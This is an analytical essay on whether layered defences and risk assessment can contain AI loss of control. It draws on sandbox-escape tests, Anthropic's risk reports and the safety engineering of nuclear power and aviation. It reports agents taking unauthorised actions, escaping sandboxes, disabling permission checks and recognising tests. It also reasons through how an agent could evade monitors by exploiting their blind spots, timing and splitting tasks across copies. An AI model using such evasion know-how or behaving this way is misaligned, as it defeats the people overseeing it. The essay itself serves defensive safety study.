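Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between two plans, each of which could kill a million people. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. In a standard analysis, the defender expects plan B and protects only against it, which saves an expected 540,000 lives. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, it will switch to A four times in ten. Protecting against both plans then saves more, an expected 576,000 lives. An AI developer that concentrates its monitors on the likeliest escape route makes a similar mistake if its agents can discover where the monitors are.

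Critics make the same objection to Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques, which borrows from fields such as nuclear safety, where nothing is trying to cause the accident. They argue that a table of shared weaknesses is therefore little help in assessing very capable systems. They are right that an adversary can make two safeguards fail at the same moment, even if the two would almost never fail together by chance. But the table is more useful than they suggest. Two of Dung and Mai's seven conditions, deception and collusion, are things an adversary would do, and if two techniques share a weakness, an adversary has to find only one way to defeat both.

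The objection also implies that a developer with a limited budget might do better to spend it on one barrier that the adversary can't break than on several weak ones. Running several home antivirus programs, for example, wouldn't keep out a state hacking agency. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, found that attackers could defeat layered filters in sequence, even where conventional attacks had failed. Extra layers also make it harder to check the argument that the whole system is safe. But nobody can be sure that a single strong barrier has no hidden flaw, and a weaker layer behind it can still raise an alarm, even if it doesn't stop an intruder.

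### Studying, retrying, copying and going round

An AI needs opportunity as well as intelligence to get through layered defences, and developers control some of the opportunities, such as the chance to study the defences. Companies use AI agents to write software, which may include the software that monitors the agents. An agent that knows how a monitor works can plan every step before it does anything suspicious.

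An adversary that can plan can also wait until the defences are down. If each of three independent layers is down for one hour in ten, all three are down together for one hour in 1,000. An accident at a random time would almost always meet at least one working layer. An agent that could tell when the layers were down would wait about six weeks on average for all three to fail at once. Brown and Cox argue more generally that patient attackers succeed more often because they act only when the odds are good.

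Retries help an agent that can fail without consequences, but they can also produce a dangerous model even if the model does no planning. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers test a model for misalignment in many ways, retrain it whenever they find a warning sign, and repeat until the signs stop. It acknowledges that each round slightly selects for models that the tests miss, since the process ends with whichever model passes.

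How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose each round of training produces a well-aligned model 20% of the time, a misaligned model that passes every test 2% of the time, and a misaligned model that fails the rest of the time. One in eleven of the models that pass is then misaligned. If training produces a well-aligned model only 1% of the time and the 2% figure stays the same, two-thirds of the models that pass are misaligned, even though the tests catch about the same share of misaligned models as before. Anthropic thinks a developer with many excellent tests might run thousands of rounds without seriously weakening them, whereas an unlucky developer with two or three tests could fail after a few rounds.

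An agent that acts through many copies can split up a suspicious task, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so that no copy does anything very alarming. A monitor that judges each copy separately may miss the plan. To catch it, the developer has to compare what different agents are doing, which takes more computing power and turns up more harmless coincidences to investigate.

The agent may also find a route that none of the layers covers, such as persuading an employee to act for it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* warns that a hostile AI might need to win in only one domain, for example cybersecurity or biosecurity, to break the defences in all of them. The paper still rates layered defence as the most promising approach to catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

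### How often would a ten-step plan succeed?

Long plans give defenders more chances to catch an attacker than short plans do. Barak (2025), a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that someone who wants a model's help to do harm has to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every request. He therefore considers detection more important than prevention.

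The same reasoning applies to an agent trying to escape. If it must complete ten steps and each carries a 10% chance of detection, the chance of completing them all unseen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Modest improvements in monitoring reduce this quickly, to 11% if the chance of detection at each step is 20%, and to 3% if it is 30%.

These figures are for a single attempt. If the agent can try ten times and detection only ends the current attempt, the chance of at least one undetected success is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 99%, so monitoring does little except delay the agent.

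The outcome is very different if the developer responds to the first detection by shutting down every copy of the agent and keeping it off. The agent then gets through only if it succeeds before anyone detects it, and the chance of that stays at 35% however many attempts it would otherwise have made. The table shows the cases in between, for an agent that would keep trying indefinitely if not stopped.

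| How often a detection ends all further attempts | Chance that the agent eventually gets through unseen |
|---|---|
| Always | 35% |
| Nine times in ten | 37% |
| Half the time | 52% |
| One time in ten | 84% |
| Never | Almost 100% |

A developer that usually responds decisively does nearly as well as one that always does. But decisive responses are disruptive. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months after the July incident, and no company could stop for that long at every alarm. If a monitor raised one false alarm in 10,000 tasks and the company ran 100,000 tasks a day, staff would face ten false alarms a day and would learn to expect the next one to be false. Reducing false alarms can therefore strengthen the defences even if the monitor detects no more real attacks, because staff will be more willing to act.

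A decisive response also makes extra copies a disadvantage for the agent. If ten copies each attempt the ten steps, the chance that none is detected is about 1 in 38,000, so a careful agent would use one copy and act once. Extra copies still help the agent if one can finish before staff react to another's mistake, or if staff shut down only the copy they caught.

All these figures assume that the agent needs all ten steps, that it learns nothing from failed attempts, and that detection at one step is independent of detection at the others. The last assumption is doubtful when one monitor watches every step. Suppose the monitor never notices half of all possible plans and has a 20% chance of catching each step of the other half. The average chance of detection is still 10% a step, but an agent that picks a plan at random now gets through 55% of the time instead of 35%, because a plan that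 escapes notice at the first step will probably escape notice at the rest.

An agent that can locate the monitor's blind spot gets through every time. A developer that tested the monitor on randomly chosen steps would measure the same 10% in every case, so it could not tell the cases apart.

### Do the replies survive growing capability?

Safeguards can be useful even if they eventually fail, because they delay the adversary. In the UK government's tests, getting past a newer model's rules took hours instead of minutes. But a faster adversary shortens the delay. A barrier that would occupy an agent for 40 days gives staff a good chance to notice the attempt. An agent that searched 100 times faster would get through the same barrier in less than ten hours, as would 100 copies that divided the search efficiently. Developers would have to keep strengthening the barrier to preserve the original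 delay.

Barak's main reply is that defenders will have AI too. The harm a misaligned system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea could have dominated the world 200 years ago with its current weapons, but today other countries contain it. Similarly, a misaligned superintelligence would be far less dangerous in a world where well-behaved systems of the same ability had most of the computing power. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and other protections at all times, rather than leaving safety work until AI can do it.

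Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* object that AI systems are much more alike than people are. If developers fail to align one system, others may turn out misaligned for the same reason, although one commenter thinks carefully chosen training data could make their values differ. This already matters in practice because developers typically use one leading model to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A developer could use an older model that it trusts more, but the capability gap between the agent and that monitor would grow with each generation. Barak's reply works if enough of the defending systems are both trustworthy and nearly as capable as the attacker, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that they are trustworthy.

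Another reply is that present-day agents still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Rein (2026), who works at METR, observes this in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, and notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the agents' written reasoning and in logs. But he doesn't expect developers to be able to rely on this. He recommends that they treat everything an agent writes as untrustworthy, and protect the systems that record and display its actions as carefully as any other critical security system.

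The evidence from 2026 suggests that this advantage is shrinking. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, drew on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concluded that existing oversight mostly works well but depends on features of today's models that may not last, such as reasoning in text that people can read. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these features were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, and 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The article also reported that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that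 needed the most complex actions.

That last finding fits the arithmetic of the ten-step plan, since a complicated escape gives a monitor more to detect. Developers therefore have a reason to build barriers that make escape more complicated, even if they can't make it impossible.

Developers can also make it harder for an agent to rehearse by keeping parts of their defences secret or changing them. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that a system not reveal which layer blocked a request, and that developers test the layers together against attackers who understand the structure. Changing the checks can work even when the agent knows every check a developer might use. Suppose there are ten possible checks, the developer runs three of them, and any escape plan would trip three of the ten. If the same three checks always run, the agent can choose a plan that avoids them. If the developer picks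 three at random each day, any plan has about a 71% chance of being caught.

This works only while the agent can't find out which checks are running, and an agent that maintains the company's software might be able to. Keeping the checks secret also stops outside researchers from finding flaws in them.

Complete secrecy can make an attack more likely. In Brown and Cox's example, the attacker is certain to attack if it can investigate only plan B. If it can investigate both plans, it sometimes learns that neither will work and gives up, so the chance of an attack falls to 72%. An AI agent might be deterred in the same way if it expected detection to end its chances of reaching its goal. A developer may therefore do best to make the strength of its response obvious and hide how it detects misbehaviour. But as an agent gets better at judging its chances, the attacks it does attempt become more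 likely to succeed.

### A limited band of capability

Several researchers expect layered defences to work against AI agents within a certain range of capability and to fail against agents above it. Agents below the range are too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the defences have little to prevent. Agents within it could do great harm, but only those above it can reliably get past several different safeguards.

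Anthropic's essay places its own method in this band. It predicts that half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting misalignment would together be enough for systems about as capable as human experts, although none would be reliable alone. To evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can interpret, and tell real opportunities from tests, while people regularly checked its work. Some of these obstacles have weakened since Anthropic published the essay in April 2025, because newer models recognise tests more often.

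According to the essay, the method is likely to start failing when systems become much better than people at reasoning, particularly about AI safety. Such systems might get past the tests in ways no human red-teamer would have thought of. Dung and Mai likewise accept that some alignment techniques may provide safety only up to a certain level of capability. Both claims are forecasts, since nobody has tested layered defences against a system that capable.

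Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a similar "sweet spot", in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but can't take power from humanity, given the measures in place against them. Better security and monitoring would raise the level of capability at which AI systems could take power, and AI systems could do much of the work of improving both. Carlsmith thinks developers might do well to slow down once they reach the sweet spot, so they have more time to work on safety with the most useful tools available.

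The sweet spot may not exist, because systems able to help that much might already be able to take over. It may also be too narrow to matter if capabilities are rising fast, or developers may be unable to get useful safety work out of systems within it. Above it, AI systems could take power if they chose to, so safety would depend mainly on their motives.

Some researchers would rather not rely on opposing an AI system even inside the band. *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article in Arbital's alignment reference work, sets out the principle that developers should never run a system that is searching for ways to hurt them. They should either give the system goals that make its search harmless or keep it from running the search. Barriers to defeat the search are a second line of defence in case both measures fail. One reason to have them is that developers may not know such a search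 is under way.

### Finding the upper edge

The most direct evidence would come from red-teaming all the layers at once. Anthropic proposes that researchers who know every safeguard should train a misaligned model to get past them all and take a harmless action that stands in for a severe one. If the model succeeds, the defences are inadequate against at least one model of that capability. If it fails, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

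Trends across generations of models could give earlier warning. It would be a bad sign if a monitor began to miss the most complicated escapes as well as the simple ones, or if an agent altered the logs and nobody found out for months. Developers could also track how much stronger their newest agents are than the models they trust to watch them.

AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the relevant properties. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring an agent's actions will be enough to prevent harm, and about whether a model's good behaviour in a scenario designed to tempt it is evidence of anything.

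A model capable enough to get past the defences might also deliberately behave well in tests, which would make it look safe. Developers would have to use weaker models that still make mistakes to estimate the capability level at which the defences fail, and stop short of that level. The margin should be larger than the improvement they expect from one generation to the next, because a developer that waits to see its defences fail may already have trained a model that can get past them.

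## Can anyone measure how much risk the defences remove?

A developer that wants to stop before the level at which its defences fail needs some estimate of how well they work. Nuclear and aviation engineers have a similar problem, because the disasters they worry about are too rare to measure directly. They estimate the risk by breaking each disaster into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure.

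### Fault trees, event trees and targets

In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree to estimate how likely a Minuteman nuclear missile was to launch by accident. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. For example, a reactor might lose its cooling if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. If each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the power supply 1 time in 1,000, cooling fails about 11 times in 10,000. The power supply accounts for 10 of those 11 failures, so adding a third pump would barely reduce the risk.

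An event tree works forwards from something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building then fails 1 time in 10, radioactive material escapes once in a million years. Analysts often use a fault tree to work out the probability at each branch.

Regulators compare the results with targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one case in 10,000 years of operation. The United States has about 95 power reactors, so if each only just met the benchmark, the country could expect one such accident a century.

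The aviation target, one failure per billion flight hours, applies to each type of failure that could destroy an airliner. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed new aircraft one system-caused accident per 10 million hours, assumed that an airliner has about 100 types of system failure that could destroy it, and divided the allowance among them. AI developers have no such record to derive a target from.

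Even with good data, the calculations can be too optimistic. In 1975 a large US government study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The world's power reactors have since operated for a combined total of about 20,000 years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because the study covered only American designs. Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled safeguards at all of them in 2011.

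### An event tree for loss of control

A simple event tree for loss of control might follow one AI system for a year and have four branches: the system attempts something harmful, escapes its isolation, continues until it is too late to stop it, and does more harm than society can absorb. The probability at each branch is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Branch | If success at one step says little about the next | If the system is good at every step |
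|---|---|---|
| It makes a harmful attempt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| It escapes from isolation | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nobody stops it in time | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Society fails to absorb the harm | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **All four happen** | **0.09%** | **3.2%** |

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The numbers are invented and only show how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. The chance of a harmful attempt is the same in both columns, but the result is about 36 times higher in the second.

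The second column may be closer to the truth for a capable agent. A system that can plan a serious attempt is probably also better than most at escaping and avoiding detection. An analyst who used the escape rate of ordinary agents in the second row would therefore probably set the figure too low.

Uncertainty about which column is right can matter more than any number within a column. An analyst who gives the first column a 90% chance of being right and the second a 10% chance should put the overall risk at about 0.4%, with four-fifths of that coming from the second column.

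The tree is more useful for comparing defences. If a better shutdown system halves the third probability and leaves the others unchanged, it halves the total in either column. A developer can therefore have some evidence that a measure removes half the risk without knowing how large the risk was. But the estimate is wrong if the measure also changes the other probabilities, for instance because managers who trust the new shutdown system accept a weaker sandbox.

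Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a longer chain that ends with the failure of preservation or recovery, but decline to put a probability on it. They argue that every step needs its own evidence, and that blocking one step reduces the risk only along that path. An event tree also needs a starting event, and there may never be one if people gradually hand over so much authority that they can't take it back.

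### How long would a test have to run?

Red-teamers could replace some of the invented numbers with measurements. If an agent escapes a sandbox 3 times in 10, a few dozen trials are enough to estimate that rate. But nobody would accept a failure rate that high at every step on a path to catastrophe, and lower rates take more trials to confirm, until testing becomes impractical.

By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, to be 95% confident of meeting the aviation target. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could instead extrapolate from the rate at which they find and fix faults, but concluded that this could not justify claims of such low failure rates.

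Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered a tester who starts with no firm belief about how often a program fails. If it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000, and about a one in a million chance of lasting another billion. Other evidence, such as good development methods or a clean record for similar programs, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found none that came close to closing the gap.

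AI developers can run enormous numbers of agents, but this only partly solves the problem. A million agents would accumulate three billion hours in 125 days. However, copies of one model share the same flaws, so a million of them working on similar tasks provide much less evidence than a million unrelated systems. Most of those hours would also include no realistic opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, and each new model needs a new test.

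Another approach is to rely less on the part that is hardest to test. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has a software-based shutdown system, backed up by a simpler one that uses no software. Because of this backup, the safety argument required the software to fail no more than about once in 1,000 to 10,000 emergencies, a rate engineers can check by simulating a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of emergencies. An AI developer could similarly rely less on a monitor whose errors are hard to predict and more on physically disconnecting the AI from the network. The overall risk of failure would still depend on how often the two safeguards fail together.

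### Safety cases, expert opinion and incident records

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. The operator sets out its main claim, the smaller claims that support it and the evidence for each, so a regulator can see where the argument is weak. The operator can include any measured failure rates and explain what it relies on where there are none.

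A safety case is only as good as the people who write and check it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors. It blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, which had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. An AI company writing a safety case for a model it is eager to release is similarly tempted to assume from the start that the model is safe.

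Analysts can also ask experts for the missing probabilities. Careful analysts first test the experts on questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who do well. This works for weather or equipment failures, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave a median of 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

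Some people give much higher figures, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Such an estimate combines guesses about future models, politics and the defences, so it can't show how much any one safeguard reduces the risk.

Incident records describe real events but are hard to turn into rates. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs in UK AISI's July test. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 10% to 35%. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1, in ordinary use inside the company, bypassed safety controls or started other agents with their permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The two rates can't be compared directly, because AISI counted whole runs of a difficult hacking challenge with the filters off, while Anthropic counted single outputs,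 mostly from everyday work.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one of the four. Public databases depend on what journalists write about. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, and it is mainly about the publication of a risk report. A rise in the number of entries could mean that AI has become more dangerous or that companies have become more open.

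Nuclear regulators learn more from a few incidents by treating each one as part of an event tree. Since 1979, American analysts have estimated how likely real reactor mishaps were to have led to core damage if the remaining safeguards had also been tested. In the AI tree, the Hugging Face breach would pass the first three branches, because the agents made the attempt, got out, and carried on until they achieved their goal. Society easily absorbed the harm, but this is weak evidence about the fourth branch, because the agents were looking for clues about a test, not trying to cause a disaster.

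### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees and event trees usually describe an accident as a series of parts that fail, but some accidents happen when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999. Its legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered the jolt, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

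Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the N-version programming experiment, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such problems. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, showing the orders that go out and the information that comes back. For each order, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it or not to give it, then look for what might cause either mistake.

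An order to stop an AI agent can go wrong in four ways, and three of them happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

| How the order can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff let the run continue after the alarm of June 27 |
| It comes too late | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alarm of July 19 |
| It ends too soon | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, before it understood what the agents had been doing |
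| Giving it causes harm | A hospital disconnects an AI system that it can't work without |

An analyst using STPA would ask what the on-call staff knew when they let the run continue on June 27, and what information they would have needed to decide differently. Someone looking only for broken parts might have overlooked that day's events, because the alarm worked.

In December 2025, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues adapted the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They wrote prompts to help analysts work out how each part of a control system could contribute to a loss of control. The parts are the controller, the process it controls, the means of acting on that process and the sensors that report back. They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

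Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple type of control system in operation. They left more complex cases for later, including systems with several AI agents, so their framework doesn't yet cover a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face. They also don't try to solve alignment, and they regard it as an open question whether the framework could apply to AI systems at least as capable as people. STPA can show that an order might come too late, but it doesn't give the probability that it will.

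A capable agent may also change the control system itself. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the approach of Leveson's book of the same name to AI, points out that an AI system can in principle act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it. It might falsify the logs a developer depends on, influence a regulator, or copy itself somewhere nobody is watching. Analysts therefore have to treat a diagram of the controls as a list of possible targets too, and ask how each line of information could be cut or corrupted.

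### What is behind Anthropic's "low" rating?

Anthropic regularly publishes a rating of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", but higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It kept that rating for Opus 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

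The detailed argument is in the August report, which covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains how the report divides up the risk. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm the safeguards would not prevent

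The total is the sum over three kinds of misalignment: misalignment Anthropic knows about, undiscovered severe misalignment that shows up in a wide range of situations, and undiscovered severe misalignment that shows up only in particular ones.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would cause | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
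| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, for chance and harm combined | Included in the previous column | Low |

The formula resembles an event tree, but Anthropic fills it in with words rather than numbers, which makes it hard to tell how much the defences contribute. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The word "low" is at least as vague, since one reader might take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

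Most of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. If the claim is true, the absence of evidence for severe misalignment is good evidence that the models are not severely misaligned. Many of the other claims fail if this one is false, as Anthropic accepts in the report. As in the second column of the event tree, one ability would weaken several safeguards at once.

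The evidence for the claim comes mostly from tests in which models did badly at hiding their reasoning or actions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model good at hiding these might also recognise the tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly as it gets larger.

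For harm that people could still reverse, Anthropic relies on four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold about 66% of the time. The first step is the most doubtful for a capable agent, which would do better to make one careful attempt. Mowshowitz adds that the warning might look much like the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

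METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do most of their planning in writing. That protection would weaken if models learned to plan without writing.

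Anthropic also has to show that it has considered the right dangers. It lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company, and argues that the list is sufficient. The LessWrong post describes this argument as unsatisfying because it amounts to Anthropic having done its best to think of others. Mowshowitz objects that showing how you would deal with eight dangers you chose yourself is little evidence of how you would deal with one you did not expect.

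Anthropic's reasoning puts the combined risk from the eight pathways at "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The adjustment is sensible, but Anthropic made it by judgement rather than by the formula. When the report came out, Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks during UK AISI's test. It published its assessment of them in October.

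### Does the rating still hold for Mythos 5.2?

Some of the evidence has weakened since August. The share of audit transcripts showing signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, as cheema notes. Mythos 5.2 also escaped from AISI's weakest sandbox without an alarm more often than earlier models did. Both findings make it harder to argue that Anthropic would have noticed a harmful goal in the model, though neither shows that it has one.

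In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the "low" rating but complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk levels are ultimately "a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, the scores go up a little with each model, and people then decide whether the change is large enough to matter.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the reasoning but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

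METR has also tried to assess the risk from agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of that work, METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without authorisation on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down. The summary gives figures for some parts of the assessment, including a monitor that caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, but the overall conclusion is qualitative.

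Anthropic does use a number for a related danger, that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can't keep up. One of its warning signs is AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated that its measurements did not show this. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by July 15, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's best estimate of the speed-up was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too close to the threshold to settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, but it lets outsiders see how close the company is. They have no comparable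 way to check how close a "low" risk of misalignment is to the next level up.

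## Can the risk be eliminated, or only reduced?

Eliminating the risk of a catastrophic loss of control would require reducing its probability to zero for every AI system, whoever runs it, and keeping it there. A careful company can do this at most for its own models, but the risk also comes from careless competitors, stolen models, and models whose weights are public.

A small risk adds up when people run it every year. If the probability of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

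1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Risk each year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

Risks from different developers add up in the same way. Ten developers who each ran an independent risk of 0.1% a year would together run a risk of about 1% a year.

The table assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If the danger lasted only ten years, perhaps because researchers then learned to give AI systems the intended goals reliably, a risk of 1% a year would add up to about 10% instead of 39%. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. But a risk that started at 0.1% and doubled every year, as AI systems became more capable, would total about 72% over ten years. Whether the yearly risk is rising or falling can matter more than its size today. If it falls fast enough,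 people can have a good chance of avoiding catastrophe without bringing it to zero.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sets a stricter standard. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of interviews about AI risk, he compares permanent control of a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) to a perpetual-motion machine. He says developers would have to create the most complex software ever made and keep it completely free of bugs for a hundred years or more. This overstates what safety requires, since most bugs harm nobody and other safeguards can catch some of the rest. But Yampolskiy is right that an irreversible catastrophe leaves no second chance, so developers couldn't use what they learned from it to improve their defences.

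### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a maintenance tag covered lights that would have alerted operators to a closed valve.

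Perrow called accidents of this kind "inevitable" because he thought no amount of care could rule them out, though they may be rare. Extra safeguards add parts, and so more ways for parts to interact. Complex systems also need staff on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled ones need staff who follow central rules without hesitation, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both. He concluded that people should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because even a rare accident could be catastrophic.

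The Hugging Face breach fits half of this description. Nobody at OpenAI foresaw that hundreds of agents would use a service for supplying software as a message board. But the system was not tightly coupled, since staff had two weeks to act after the June 27 alarm. More capable agents could shorten that time, though developers can lengthen it, for instance by making agents wait for approval before they use a new connection.

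Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, challenged Perrow's pessimism in the 1980s. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres and the crews of US aircraft carriers. Carrier crews follow the chain of command in routine work, but when flying gets busy they defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. In one case, a sailor reported losing a tool that a jet engine could have sucked in. The commander sent the aircraft in the air to land ashore, and the next day he publicly praised the sailor. The crews apparently avoided Perrow's dilemma by switching between following the chain of command and deferring to expertise.

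AI companies can copy some of this, and OpenAI's new 30-minute rule already makes stopping the default after a severe alert.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead. Pilots were about to take off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, because a warning system had nearly caused the disaster it was there to prevent. But the officer did stop the aircraft, and no nuclear weapon went off by accident in that crisis or since, so believers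 in high reliability can also cite the record as support.

The carrier crews had advantages that AI developers lack. They practised the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changed slowly, and they could learn from small mistakes. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and a capable agent may learn from its own failures too. Perrow's argument therefore gives good reason to expect more accidents with AI agents, but it doesn't show that one of them must be catastrophic. That depends on whether people can still recover from the accident.

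### What computability theory rules out

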